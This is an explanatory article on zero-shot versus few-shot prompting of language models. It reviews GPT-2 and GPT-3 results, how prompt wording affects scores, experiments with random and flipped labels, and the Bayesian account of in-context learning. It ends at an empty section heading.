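# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting of large language models, and the effect of instruction tuning and RLHF

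## What are zero-shot and few-shot prompts?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text, and a prompt is the text a user gives it. A zero-shot prompt states a task and gives the input, with no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a small number of solved examples before the input. The usual definitions come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3. That model generally did better when the prompt included examples. Developers have since added further training on instructions and human preferences, and many people now think this training has made examples unnecessary. Whether they are right, and which part of the training is responsible, depends largely on the comparison used.

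### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text w₁, …, wₙ is then a product, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. To produce text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

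Nothing in this procedure marks a prompt as a request. Lambert illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, and the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and fragments of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which has the further training, produced two sentences about Bush and his terms of office. Both outputs contain the right name, and they differ mostly in where the answer stops. A base model may also continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are a common kind of text. Solved examples help avoid this because they make an answer the likely continuation.

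### One task, four prompts

Suppose a shop wants to sort messages from its customers into billing, delivery and returns. A zero-shot prompt could look like this:

```
Sort the customer message into one category: billing, delivery or returns.

Message: You charged me twice for the same order.
Category:
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single example:

```
Sort the customer message into one category: billing, delivery or returns.

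Message: My parcel still has not arrived.
Category: delivery

Message: You charged me twice for the same order.
Category:
```

A few-shot prompt can do without the instruction altogether:

```
Message: My parcel still has not arrived.
Category: delivery

Message: How do I send these shoes back?
Category: returns

Message: The invoice shows the wrong amount.
Category: billing

Message: You charged me twice for the same order.
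Category:
```

The fourth version has both the instruction and the examples:

```
Sort the customer message into one category: billing, delivery or returns.

Message: My parcel still has not arrived.
Category: delivery

Message: How do I send these shoes back?
Category: returns

Message: The invoice shows the wrong amount.
Category: billing

Message: You charged me twice for the same order.
Category:
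```

Without an instruction, the examples only imply the task. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives an even barer case, the line "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", which amounts to a request for a Spanish translation. Instructions and examples carry partly different information. If the shop left out the instruction and none of its examples was a billing message, nothing in the prompt would show that the billing category exists. The instruction, however, does not settle how to classify a message from a customer who wants a refund for a parcel that never arrived, while one well-chosen example would. Brown and colleagues thought a bare instruction "unfairly hard" in some cases, such as a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which leaves open what the table should contain.

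"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" usually used between 10 and 100 examples in its few-shot prompts, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. It drew the examples at random from each task's training data and included an instruction for only some of the tasks. A zero-shot prompt with an instruction and a few-shot prompt without one differ in both the instruction and the examples, so a difference in score between them does not measure the effect of the examples alone.

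Let I stand for the instruction, x for the new input, y for the answer, and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) for k solved examples. With a zero-shot prompt the model samples its answer from

P(y | I, x)

and with an instruction and k examples it samples from

P(y | I, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

P is the same function in both lines, with the same weights. The examples change what the model conditions on but have no lasting effect on the model. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) uses nearly this formula but adds two parts that the short notation leaves implicit: a pattern, which lays out the input (here the words "Message:" and "Category:"), and a verbalizer, which turns each label into a word. The tester has to choose both, as well as how to read off the answer. Instead of sampling, the tester can compute the probability of each permitted answer and take the highest.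 *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the prediction this way.

Brown and colleagues gave the name "in-context learning" to a model's use of information in the prompt without any change to its weights. One passage in their paper counts an instruction alone as enough, but another equates the term with few-shot prompting, which is the narrower sense that Dong and colleagues use. The broader sense is more useful here because it covers both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" can mislead in either sense, because the prompt may only specify a task the model could already perform. "Few-shot learning" also has an older meaning in machine learning, which is adapting a model's weights with a handful of examples. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged.

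### Measuring the gap

Write S₀ for a model's score on some test with a zero-shot prompt and Sₖ for its score on the same test with k examples. The gap is

Sₖ − S₀.

The gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy can be negative. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of six datasets, first with only an instruction and then with 100, 200 or 300 examples added (far more than most few-shot prompts contain). On elementary mathematics questions, 100 examples raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%, a gap of 8 points. The gap was 6 points with 200 examples and 4 with 300, so it depends on k, the number of examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 88.5% with 100 examples. This gap of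 −1.5 points is a difference of three questions out of 200, too few to conclude that the examples did harm.

Now let a developer put the model through another stage of training, and mark the scores afterwards with a prime. The effect of the stage on the gap is the gap after it minus the gap before it:

(S′ₖ − S′₀) − (Sₖ − S₀)

The same four numbers in another order give (S′ₖ − Sₖ) − (S′₀ − S₀), the change in the few-shot score minus the change in the zero-shot score. A negative result therefore means only that the zero-shot score rose by more, or fell by less, than the few-shot score. Quite different histories can lie behind it, as these invented scores out of 100 show:

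| | Zero-shot score | Few-shot score | Gap | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training stage | 50 | 70 | 20 | – |
| After: zero-shot improves | 65 | 70 | 5 | −15 |
| After: few-shot worsens | 50 | 55 | 5 | −15 |
| After: both near the ceiling | 93 | 98 | 5 | −15 |

When only the zero-shot score improves, people who write prompts without examples benefit and nobody loses. When only the few-shot score falls, the gap shrinks by the same 15 points, but the model has become less useful. When scores are near the maximum, the gap is small mainly because the test leaves little room for improvement. With a zero-shot score of 93, examples could add at most 7 points. The examples in that row actually remove a larger share of the errors than they did before the training stage. They cut errors from 7 in 100 to 2, or about 70%, compared with 50 to 30, or 40%, before. The gap might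 well widen again on a harder test. A smaller gap is therefore hard to interpret without the zero-shot and few-shot scores from both before and after training.

### The training stages after the base model

Post-training is the name for everything that developers do to a model's weights after the base model. Three methods make up most of it.

In supervised instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, developers collect instructions paired with good answers and continue next-token training on those pairs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines the loss as the sum of −log P(answer | prompt) over all the pairs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that only the answer's tokens count towards this loss, so the model isn't trained to write instructions. In the book's example, the prompt is a request to summarise an article, followed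 by the article, and the correct answer is a summary. This prompt is zero-shot, and training on many such pairs directly raises P(y | I, x), the probability of the answer given the instruction and input, at least for the tasks in the collection.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. The score applies to a whole answer, whereas supervised tuning works token by token. Many developers of open models instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Some writers count DPO as a form of RLHF, though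 strictly it does not use reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as running a piece of code or comparing a number with the known solution. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using RLVR rather than RLHF because every training prompt had an unambiguous check, while a trained reward model would have added noise. The shop could also use RLVR for its sorting task if someone had already labelled the messages.

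The supervised stage normally comes first because reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers, so the model must already produce reasonable ones. Lambert describes how the rest of the sequence has grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used supervised tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3 (2024) went from supervised tuning to preference training to RLVR. *Jais 3* (2026) reports the same order for an Arabic-centred model, although its preference stage was narrowly aimed at stopping the endless repetition that remained after the supervised stage. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through supervised training and reinforcement learning, then both again, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as the same pipeline run twice. R1's last round combined automatic checks with reward models for preferences.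 Some recipes from 2026 train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

Comparing a base model with the finished product therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages. To isolate RLHF, a researcher needs copies of the model saved just before and just after that stage, and many developers do not release them. Olmo 3, an open family of models, is an exception, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) could study copies saved after supervised tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, as well as a version in which reinforcement learning started directly from the base model.

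Sources also use the term "instruction tuning" differently. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats it as another name for supervised fine-tuning, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also reserves it for the supervised process. Google uses it for post-training as a whole. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) has a section headed "Instruction-Tuning" that describes training on the outputs of a larger model and then reinforcement learning, with rewards that come partly from human feedback and partly from checks on code and mathematics. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same heading. The difference between the "pre-trained" and "instruction-tuned" versions of Gemma 3 therefore can't be attributed to supervised examples alone.

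"Zero-shot" can be misread too, because it refers only to the number of examples in the prompt, not to what the training data contained. Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. They also noted that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, could translate a little between French and English because about 10 megabytes of French remained in its training text after OpenAI had filtered it to keep only English. The distinction matters more after supervised instruction tuning, since the training pairs may include thousands of messages to sort into categories, and the prompt for the shop's task would still be zero-shot. To find out whether such training improves instruction following in general or only on tasks that resemble the training pairs, researchers have to keep whole types of task out of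 the training data and test on those.

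## How large was the gap in models trained only to predict text?

In GPT-3, the gap ranged from almost nothing on some tests to nearly 60 points on one, and it often grew with model size. All the results below come from OpenAI base models from 2019 to 2021, so they can't be used to estimate how much examples help a model released in 2026.

### GPT-2 and the "TL;DR:" cue

The comparison grew out of work on GPT-2. For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four base models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They reasoned that such text already contains examples of tasks being done. For instance, a writer may quote a French sentence and then give the English, so a model that predicts web text well should learn some translation. To get the models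 to use these abilities without further training, they ended the prompt with words that tend to come just before the kind of text they wanted.

The cue for summaries was "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people online put before a brief version of a long post. Radford and colleagues added it to the end of a news article, let GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. They scored these by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary. The cue raised the average score from 15.0 to 21.4, but the summaries were still poor, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. GPT-2 did better on questions about a passage, where the cue was "A:". It matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs from the same dataset.

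The paper describes all of this as zero-shot, but some of its prompts contained solved examples. The translation prompts listed pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, and the prompts for factual questions began with sample questions and answers to show that answers should be short. Brown and colleagues later pointed out that these tests were one-shot or few-shot, and they measured the conditions separately for GPT-3.

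### GPT-3 with no examples, one example and many

Brown and colleagues trained eight base models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. "GPT-3" usually means the largest. They tested every model with no examples, with one, and with a larger number that depended on the test, such as 15 for LAMBADA, 64 for TriviaQA and 100 for a set of word puzzles. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where the data allowed it, they tried several numbers of examples on separate questions and used the one that worked best.

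The largest model's scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 46.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 27.1 |
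| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 18.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 10.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

TriviaQA and WebQuestions both test recall of facts without a reference text, but the gap on WebQuestions is four times as large. Brown and colleagues suspected that its questions or the style of its answers differed from most of GPT-3's training data. If so, much of the 27-point gap came from adapting to the test's style, since the facts had to be in the model's weights already.

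The same effect is clearer on LAMBADA. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in a plain passage indicates that the next word has to end the sentence. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. When they filtered out common words of this kind, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 63.2%, about as much as few-shot examples later raised GPT-3's. GPT-3's few-shot prompts conveyed the constraint by presenting each example as a fill-in-the-blank exercise followed by the missing word. A single example lowered the score, which Brown and colleagues thought was perhaps because the models needed several to recognise the pattern.

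The word puzzles are the best evidence in the paper that a model can pick up something new from a prompt. In the first row of the table, GPT-3 had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". Brown and colleagues invented such puzzles because they were unlikely to appear in the training text, and they concluded from the near-zero zero-shot scores that the model appeared to learn the task from the examples. However, all five kinds of puzzle used the same instruction, which was to unscramble the letters into a word. It did not mention the inserted symbols, or that the word in another puzzle was spelled backwards. Some of the 59 points may therefore reflect information that a fuller instruction could have given.

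Examples hardly helped on HellaSwag, the Winograd pronoun puzzles (88.3% to 88.6%) or the harder set of ARC science questions (51.4% to 51.5%). In all of these tests, the software picks the option with the highest probability from a fixed set, so the model cannot give an off-task answer. That cannot fully explain the small gains, because examples raised the score on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice science test, from 57.6% to 65.4%.

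The gap can also be wide when the model shows no ability at the task. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 0% zero-shot at every model size and 49.4% with 32 examples. Guessing gives about 50%, so the score with examples was no better than chance, and the zero-shot score must come from the way the test prompted the model or read its answers.

### How the gap changed with model size

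Averaged over 42 tests, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so the gap widened. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models make better use of the prompt, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. The individual tests are less tidy. These are the gaps at four of the eight sizes, worked out from Brown and colleagues' full results:

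| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −6.6 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| WebQuestions | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| Winogrande (harder pronoun puzzles) | −0.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 3.2 | 28.0 | 14.8 | 18.0 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first three rows fit the general claim. On LAMBADA, the smallest model got worse with examples, falling from 42.7% to 22.0%, presumably because the fill-in-the-blank format interfered with its predictions more than it helped. Models with 2.7 billion or more parameters improved with the same format.

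On TriviaQA, however, the gap more than halved between 13 and 175 billion parameters, as the zero-shot score rose from 41.8% to 64.3% and the few-shot score rose from 57.5% to 71.2%. These models had no instruction tuning or RLHF, so a small gap in a later, larger model is not enough to show that post-training narrowed it.

In translation, the few-shot score rose with each increase in model size, but the zero-shot score jumped from 3.1 at 1.3 billion parameters to 20.6 at 2.7 billion, then fell to 15.1 at 6.7 billion. The zero-shot score probably depended heavily on whether the model treated the prompt as a request for a translation. The model's French is unlikely to have got worse between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, since its few-shot score improved. The zero-shot prompt also asked for the translation in a question, while the few-shot prompt gave each sentence followed by an equals sign,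 so the 18-point gap in the largest model is not the effect of examples alone.

### Why a bare instruction is a weak cue

A base model may continue an instruction without carrying it out, as with the question about the capital of France. On a web page, the shop's instruction to sort a customer message might introduce an exercise for new staff, followed by ten more messages, with the answers on another page. It might also appear in an article about customer service that goes on to discuss why the categories overlap.

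Brown and colleagues tried to get GPT-3 to write news articles by giving it only a plausible first sentence. The model often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and added replies to it. They solved the problem by putting three complete articles at the start of the prompt.

Translation prompts fail similarly. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, examined prompts that give a French sentence after the words "Translate French to English:". The most common failure was to write another French sentence, which is a reasonable continuation if the text to be translated is a paragraph long. In their tests with OpenAI's zero-shot wording, the model sometimes printed blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in.

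If an output that ignores the task never counts as correct, a model's score is the product of two quantities:

P(correct) = P(attempts the task) × P(correct | attempts the task)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts a translation half the time and gets 80% of its attempts right. Its zero-shot score is 40%. If examples raise the share of attempts to 95% but leave the accuracy of those attempts unchanged, the few-shot score is 76%. The 36-point gap is real for anyone using the model, but the model translates no better than before. A better zero-shot prompt could also raise the share of attempts, and the first serious objection to the GPT-3 results was based on this possibility.

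### The objection from Reynolds and McDonell

Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned. A few dozen sentence pairs cannot teach a model French vocabulary and grammar, so it must have learned them in training. If the examples only identify the task, a well-chosen zero-shot prompt should work as well.

To test this they returned to French-to-English translation, using Babbage and Curie, two GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its paid interface. OpenAI had not published their sizes, and Reynolds and McDonell assumed that they matched the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models in the original paper. They compared OpenAI's wording with two of their own. The first, the "simple colon" prompt, contained no instruction:

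```
French: [the French sentence]
English:
```

The second introduced the French phrase and then continued: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Both read like the beginning of a document in which a translation is almost bound to come next, and the second also implies that it will be a good one. The BLEU scores were:

| Model and wording | Zero-shot | One-shot | 10-shot |
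|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage, OpenAI's wording | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Babbage, simple colon | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| Babbage, masterful translator | 26.5 | – | – |
| Curie, OpenAI's wording | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Curie, simple colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Curie, masterful translator | 32.9 | – | – |

With OpenAI's wording, ten examples raised each model's score by 9.2 points. With the simple colon prompt, they raised it by 0.6 on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie. On Curie, both new zero-shot prompts beat OpenAI's wording with ten examples by at least 5 points. A single example made the simple colon prompt worse on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so its content leaked into the translation. More examples make this less likely, because a long list of unrelated pairs does not look like a story.

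This is good evidence that a poor zero-shot prompt caused much of the published gap in translation, but it does not show that the gap was zero. Interface limits restricted Reynolds and McDonell to ten examples. Brown and colleagues used 64 and reported 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model, 5 points above the best zero-shot result on Curie. That comparison is uncertain because the repeat of OpenAI's one-shot test on Curie scored 24.1, while the published score was 31.4. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that OpenAI might have changed its interface since, or that some unreported setting differed.

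They also measured only one task, translation, for lack of time and money. They reported that simple format changes improved many of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, particularly for question answering, but gave no scores. Their account should work best for tasks like translation, since the model must already know both languages. It is less convincing for the symbol puzzles, which GPT-3 had probably never seen in that form, although nobody in either study tried a zero-shot prompt that described the puzzle properly.

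Reynolds and McDonell proposed reporting scores with and without the outputs that never attempt the task, which would separate the two factors in the formula above. They predicted that zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be much closer, and perhaps equal, once those outputs were excluded, but they did not run the test.

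## What does a model learn from examples in the prompt?

Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples only help a model find a task it already knows. If so, the answers in the examples should hardly need to be correct. Researchers have since tested this with random, reversed and nonsense answers. The results support their argument only in part, because many models, especially larger ones, can also learn a new rule from examples.

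An example conveys several things. When the shop's prompt shows "My parcel still has not arrived" followed by "delivery", it indicates the task (sorting messages by subject), one of the allowed answers, the format (a single word after "Category:") and the kind of input to expect (short customer messages). It also shows how inputs map to answers, in this case that late parcels count as delivery. A model that already associates late parcels with the word "delivery" hardly needs this last piece of information, but it would need it if the shop used category codes such as "Q7".

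Most of the experiments use classification tasks, in which the answer is called a label. For film reviews, the main variants are:

| Labels in the examples | A good review | A bad review | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | The usual few-shot score |
| Random | either word, by chance | either word, by chance | What examples add without information about the rule |
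| Flipped | negative | positive | Whether examples can outweigh the usual meaning of the words |
| Unrelated | foo | bar | Whether the model can pick up a rule that the label words do not give away |

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the allowed set. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Most models still did clearly better with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

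Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the comparisons. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the test used the probability of each label given the input. The drop was at most 2 points with the reverse method, which uses the probability of the input given each label, presumably because the model then never has to produce a label. When the examples contained only inputs or only labels, which removed the paired format, scores were close to the zero-shot level or below it. They concluded that most of the gain from examples comes from the allowed answers, the kind of input and the format. If so, a tester with no labelled data could get most of the gain by pairing real inputs with labels picked at random from the allowed answers.

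Their results include exceptions. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, and nearly 14 on one set of financial news with random labels. Even with correct labels, several models did little better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Random labels can do little to lower a score that is already near chance, so these cases make labels look less important than they are.

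*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. On average, each percentage point of incorrect labels cost about 0.31 points of accuracy. With two possible labels, random ones are right half the time, so this slope implies a loss of about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 on a hate-speech dataset, and the datasets with the flattest slopes tended to be those on which the model could barely do the task. The paper also proposed a ratio that fits the question of the gap well:

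(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − zero-shot score)

The ratio's denominator is the gap, so a ratio of 0 means that none of the gap depends on correct labels, and 1 means that all of it does. The ratio varied widely between datasets, which makes the small average loss that Min and colleagues reported a poor predictor of the loss on any particular task.

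Accuracy may not show the full effect of random labels. If they reduce the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still gets a two-way question right. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore also measured probabilities, using every number of examples that fit in the prompt. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made it worse. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the average log-probability of the correct label on film reviews fell by 0.51, a drop of about 40% in the typical probability. The harm grew with the number of examples and was greater in larger models. Min and colleagues had used 16 examples in most tests, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

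Their finding about the allowed answers has held up better. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) found that models in effect treated the labels in the prompt as the full list of answers. Liu gave base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", each followed by "dog" or "cat". With a balanced mix of labels, Qwen3-8B classified 86% of new dog descriptions correctly. When seven of the eight labels were "cat", its accuracy fell to 42%, and when all eight were "cat", it fell to zero. When Liu used five nonsense words as labels, four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42% to 67% on the nonsense words.

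The examples' inputs can also mislead the model. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that examples with correct answers can cause errors when their inputs are of a different kind from the new input.

### Recognising a task and learning a new rule

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated two abilities that ordinary few-shot scores combine. "Task recognition" means identifying a familiar task and then relying on what the model learned in training. "Task learning" means picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the examples. When the examples have random labels, the model can rely only on task recognition. To measure task learning, the researchers removed every word that described the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, reassigned for each prompt. The number 0 might mean "positive" in one prompt and "negative"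 in the next, so the model could learn its meaning only from the examples.

Both tests covered 16 classification datasets and three families of base models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, scores barely changed with model size or the number of examples, and even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, beat guessing by about 10 points. With arbitrary labels, small models scored poorly, but scores rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, given 16 examples, did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the real labels.

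These results help reconcile the earlier findings. A small model gains from examples mainly by recognising the task, so wrong labels do it little harm. A large model also uses the labels, so correct labels help it more and wrong ones hurt it more. The balance between recognising the task and using the labels can also shift during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete while a base model trains, and that stronger competition goes with worse few-shot performance.

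Arbitrary labels are a fairly weak test of learning something new. A model may recognise that the inputs are film reviews, use an ability it already had to separate good from bad, and learn only which number stands for which. Pan and colleagues accept that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. Kossen and colleagues built a harder test from private messages that two of the researchers had exchanged. The model had to identify who wrote each message, and it could not have learned their writing styles in training. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the larger Llama 2 models did best. Training had presumably covered the general task of identifying an author, but the models had to get the rule for these two people from the examples.

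### Flipped labels

Flipped labels in the examples conflict with what a model learned about the words in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei et al. (2023) tested five families of models with 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50% on a two-way task. When all the labels in the examples were flipped, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. The GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance, even at 175 billion parameters, and the smallest models barely changed their answers.

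Lu and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a label's usual meaning as they get larger. The best evidence comes from Google's PaLM, whose three sizes, from 8 to 540 billion parameters, were trained on the same data. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, whereas its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. The comparison of OpenAI models is weaker evidence because the newer models' sizes are unknown and their training also differs from GPT-3's.

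Later work confirms that flipped labels sway larger models more, but it does not confirm a fixed size threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 1,000 prompts per dataset and found the same trend both before and after instruction tuning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested four Qwen3 base models of up to 8 billion parameters, subtracting the log-probability of the label that the words suggested from that of the label that the examples called for. The difference was −0.03 in the smallest model, then 0.14, 0.35 and 1.05 in the largest, where the label from the examples was nearly three times as probable. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore followed flipped labels on this task, although GPT-3, at more than 20 times the size, had performed only at chance in the 2023 tests.

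Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached a more negative conclusion from eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight whose labels were flipped. It followed the flipped rule about half the time, so the examples disrupted its usual answers without replacing them. Krishna Kumar also reported a "semantic override" rate of zero in every model. The measure counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible, so the zero is not evidence. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, so the flipped examples contradicted the instruction as well as the usual meaning of the labels.

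How well a model learns from flipped examples also depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion parameters improved with flipped examples on tasks that depend on a text in the prompt. Some of these models used state-space layers instead of the attention mechanism found in most language models. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a task that asks whether a list of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" reversed. It found that examples alone worked very badly, while updating the model's weights worked much better.

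Kossen and colleagues disagree with Lu and colleagues about both small and large models. In their tests, smaller models changed their predictions in response to flipped labels, and even large models remained less certain with flipped labels than with correct ones. This difference levelled off as examples were added, up to the prompt's maximum length. Explaining in the prompt that the labels were reversed helped when there were few examples but made no difference when there were many.

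### The Bayesian account

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a theory of how next-token training could produce few-shot learning. Documents usually stick to one kind of content. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the words so far what kind of document they belong to, which the paper calls the document's "concept". A few-shot prompt relies on the same ability. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the earlier lines indicate that nationality comes next.

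If each concept corresponds to a task, the theory says in simplified form that

p(y | prompt) = Σ p(y | x, task) × p(task | prompt)

where x is the new input, y is the answer and the sum runs over all the tasks the model knows. The first factor is how the model would answer if the task were certain. The second is how probable each task is given the prompt, and this is the part that examples change.

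Suppose a prompt contains product reviews with one-word labels, and the model considers only two tasks. Before any examples, it gives a probability of 0.6 to sentiment and 0.4 to topic. These starting values are called the prior. Each example, such as a phone review followed by "electronics", is four times as likely if the task is topic. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood of the examples and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After two examples,

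p(topic | prompt) = (0.4 × 4²) / (0.4 × 4² + 0.6 × 1²) = 6.4 / 7.0 ≈ 0.91

The probability that the task is topic classification would be 0.73 with one example and 0.99 with four. Suppose the new input is a laptop review, and the model would answer "electronics" with a probability of 0.9 if the task were topic classification and never if it were sentiment classification. The probability of "electronics" then rises from 0.36 with no examples to 0.82 with two. As in the translation example, the model is no better at the task itself, since the 0.9 stays the same.

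An instruction can also make the right task more probable, by shifting the prior. If the prompt begins with "Name the topic of each review", the probability of the topic task might be 0.95 before the first example. Two examples then raise it to 0.997, a gain of less than 5 points, compared with 51 points without the instruction. On this account, training a model to respond more strongly to instructions would shrink the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance even if the model's use of examples stayed the same. Min and colleagues similarly suggested that instructions and examples have largely the same role of bringing out an ability the model already has.

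The theory also explains why examples with random labels can help. A review followed by "positive" is much more likely in a sentiment task than in a topic task, even if the review is negative, so a wrong label can still help the model identify the task. The inputs also help identify it, and Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the error falls as each example gets longer.

They tested the theory on small networks trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they trained a network on text with only one concept, extra examples made no difference, as the theory predicts, because there was nothing to infer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) later extended the Bayesian approach to large language models, using one model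 for the effects of both examples and direct changes to a network's internal activity.

### Objections to the Bayesian account

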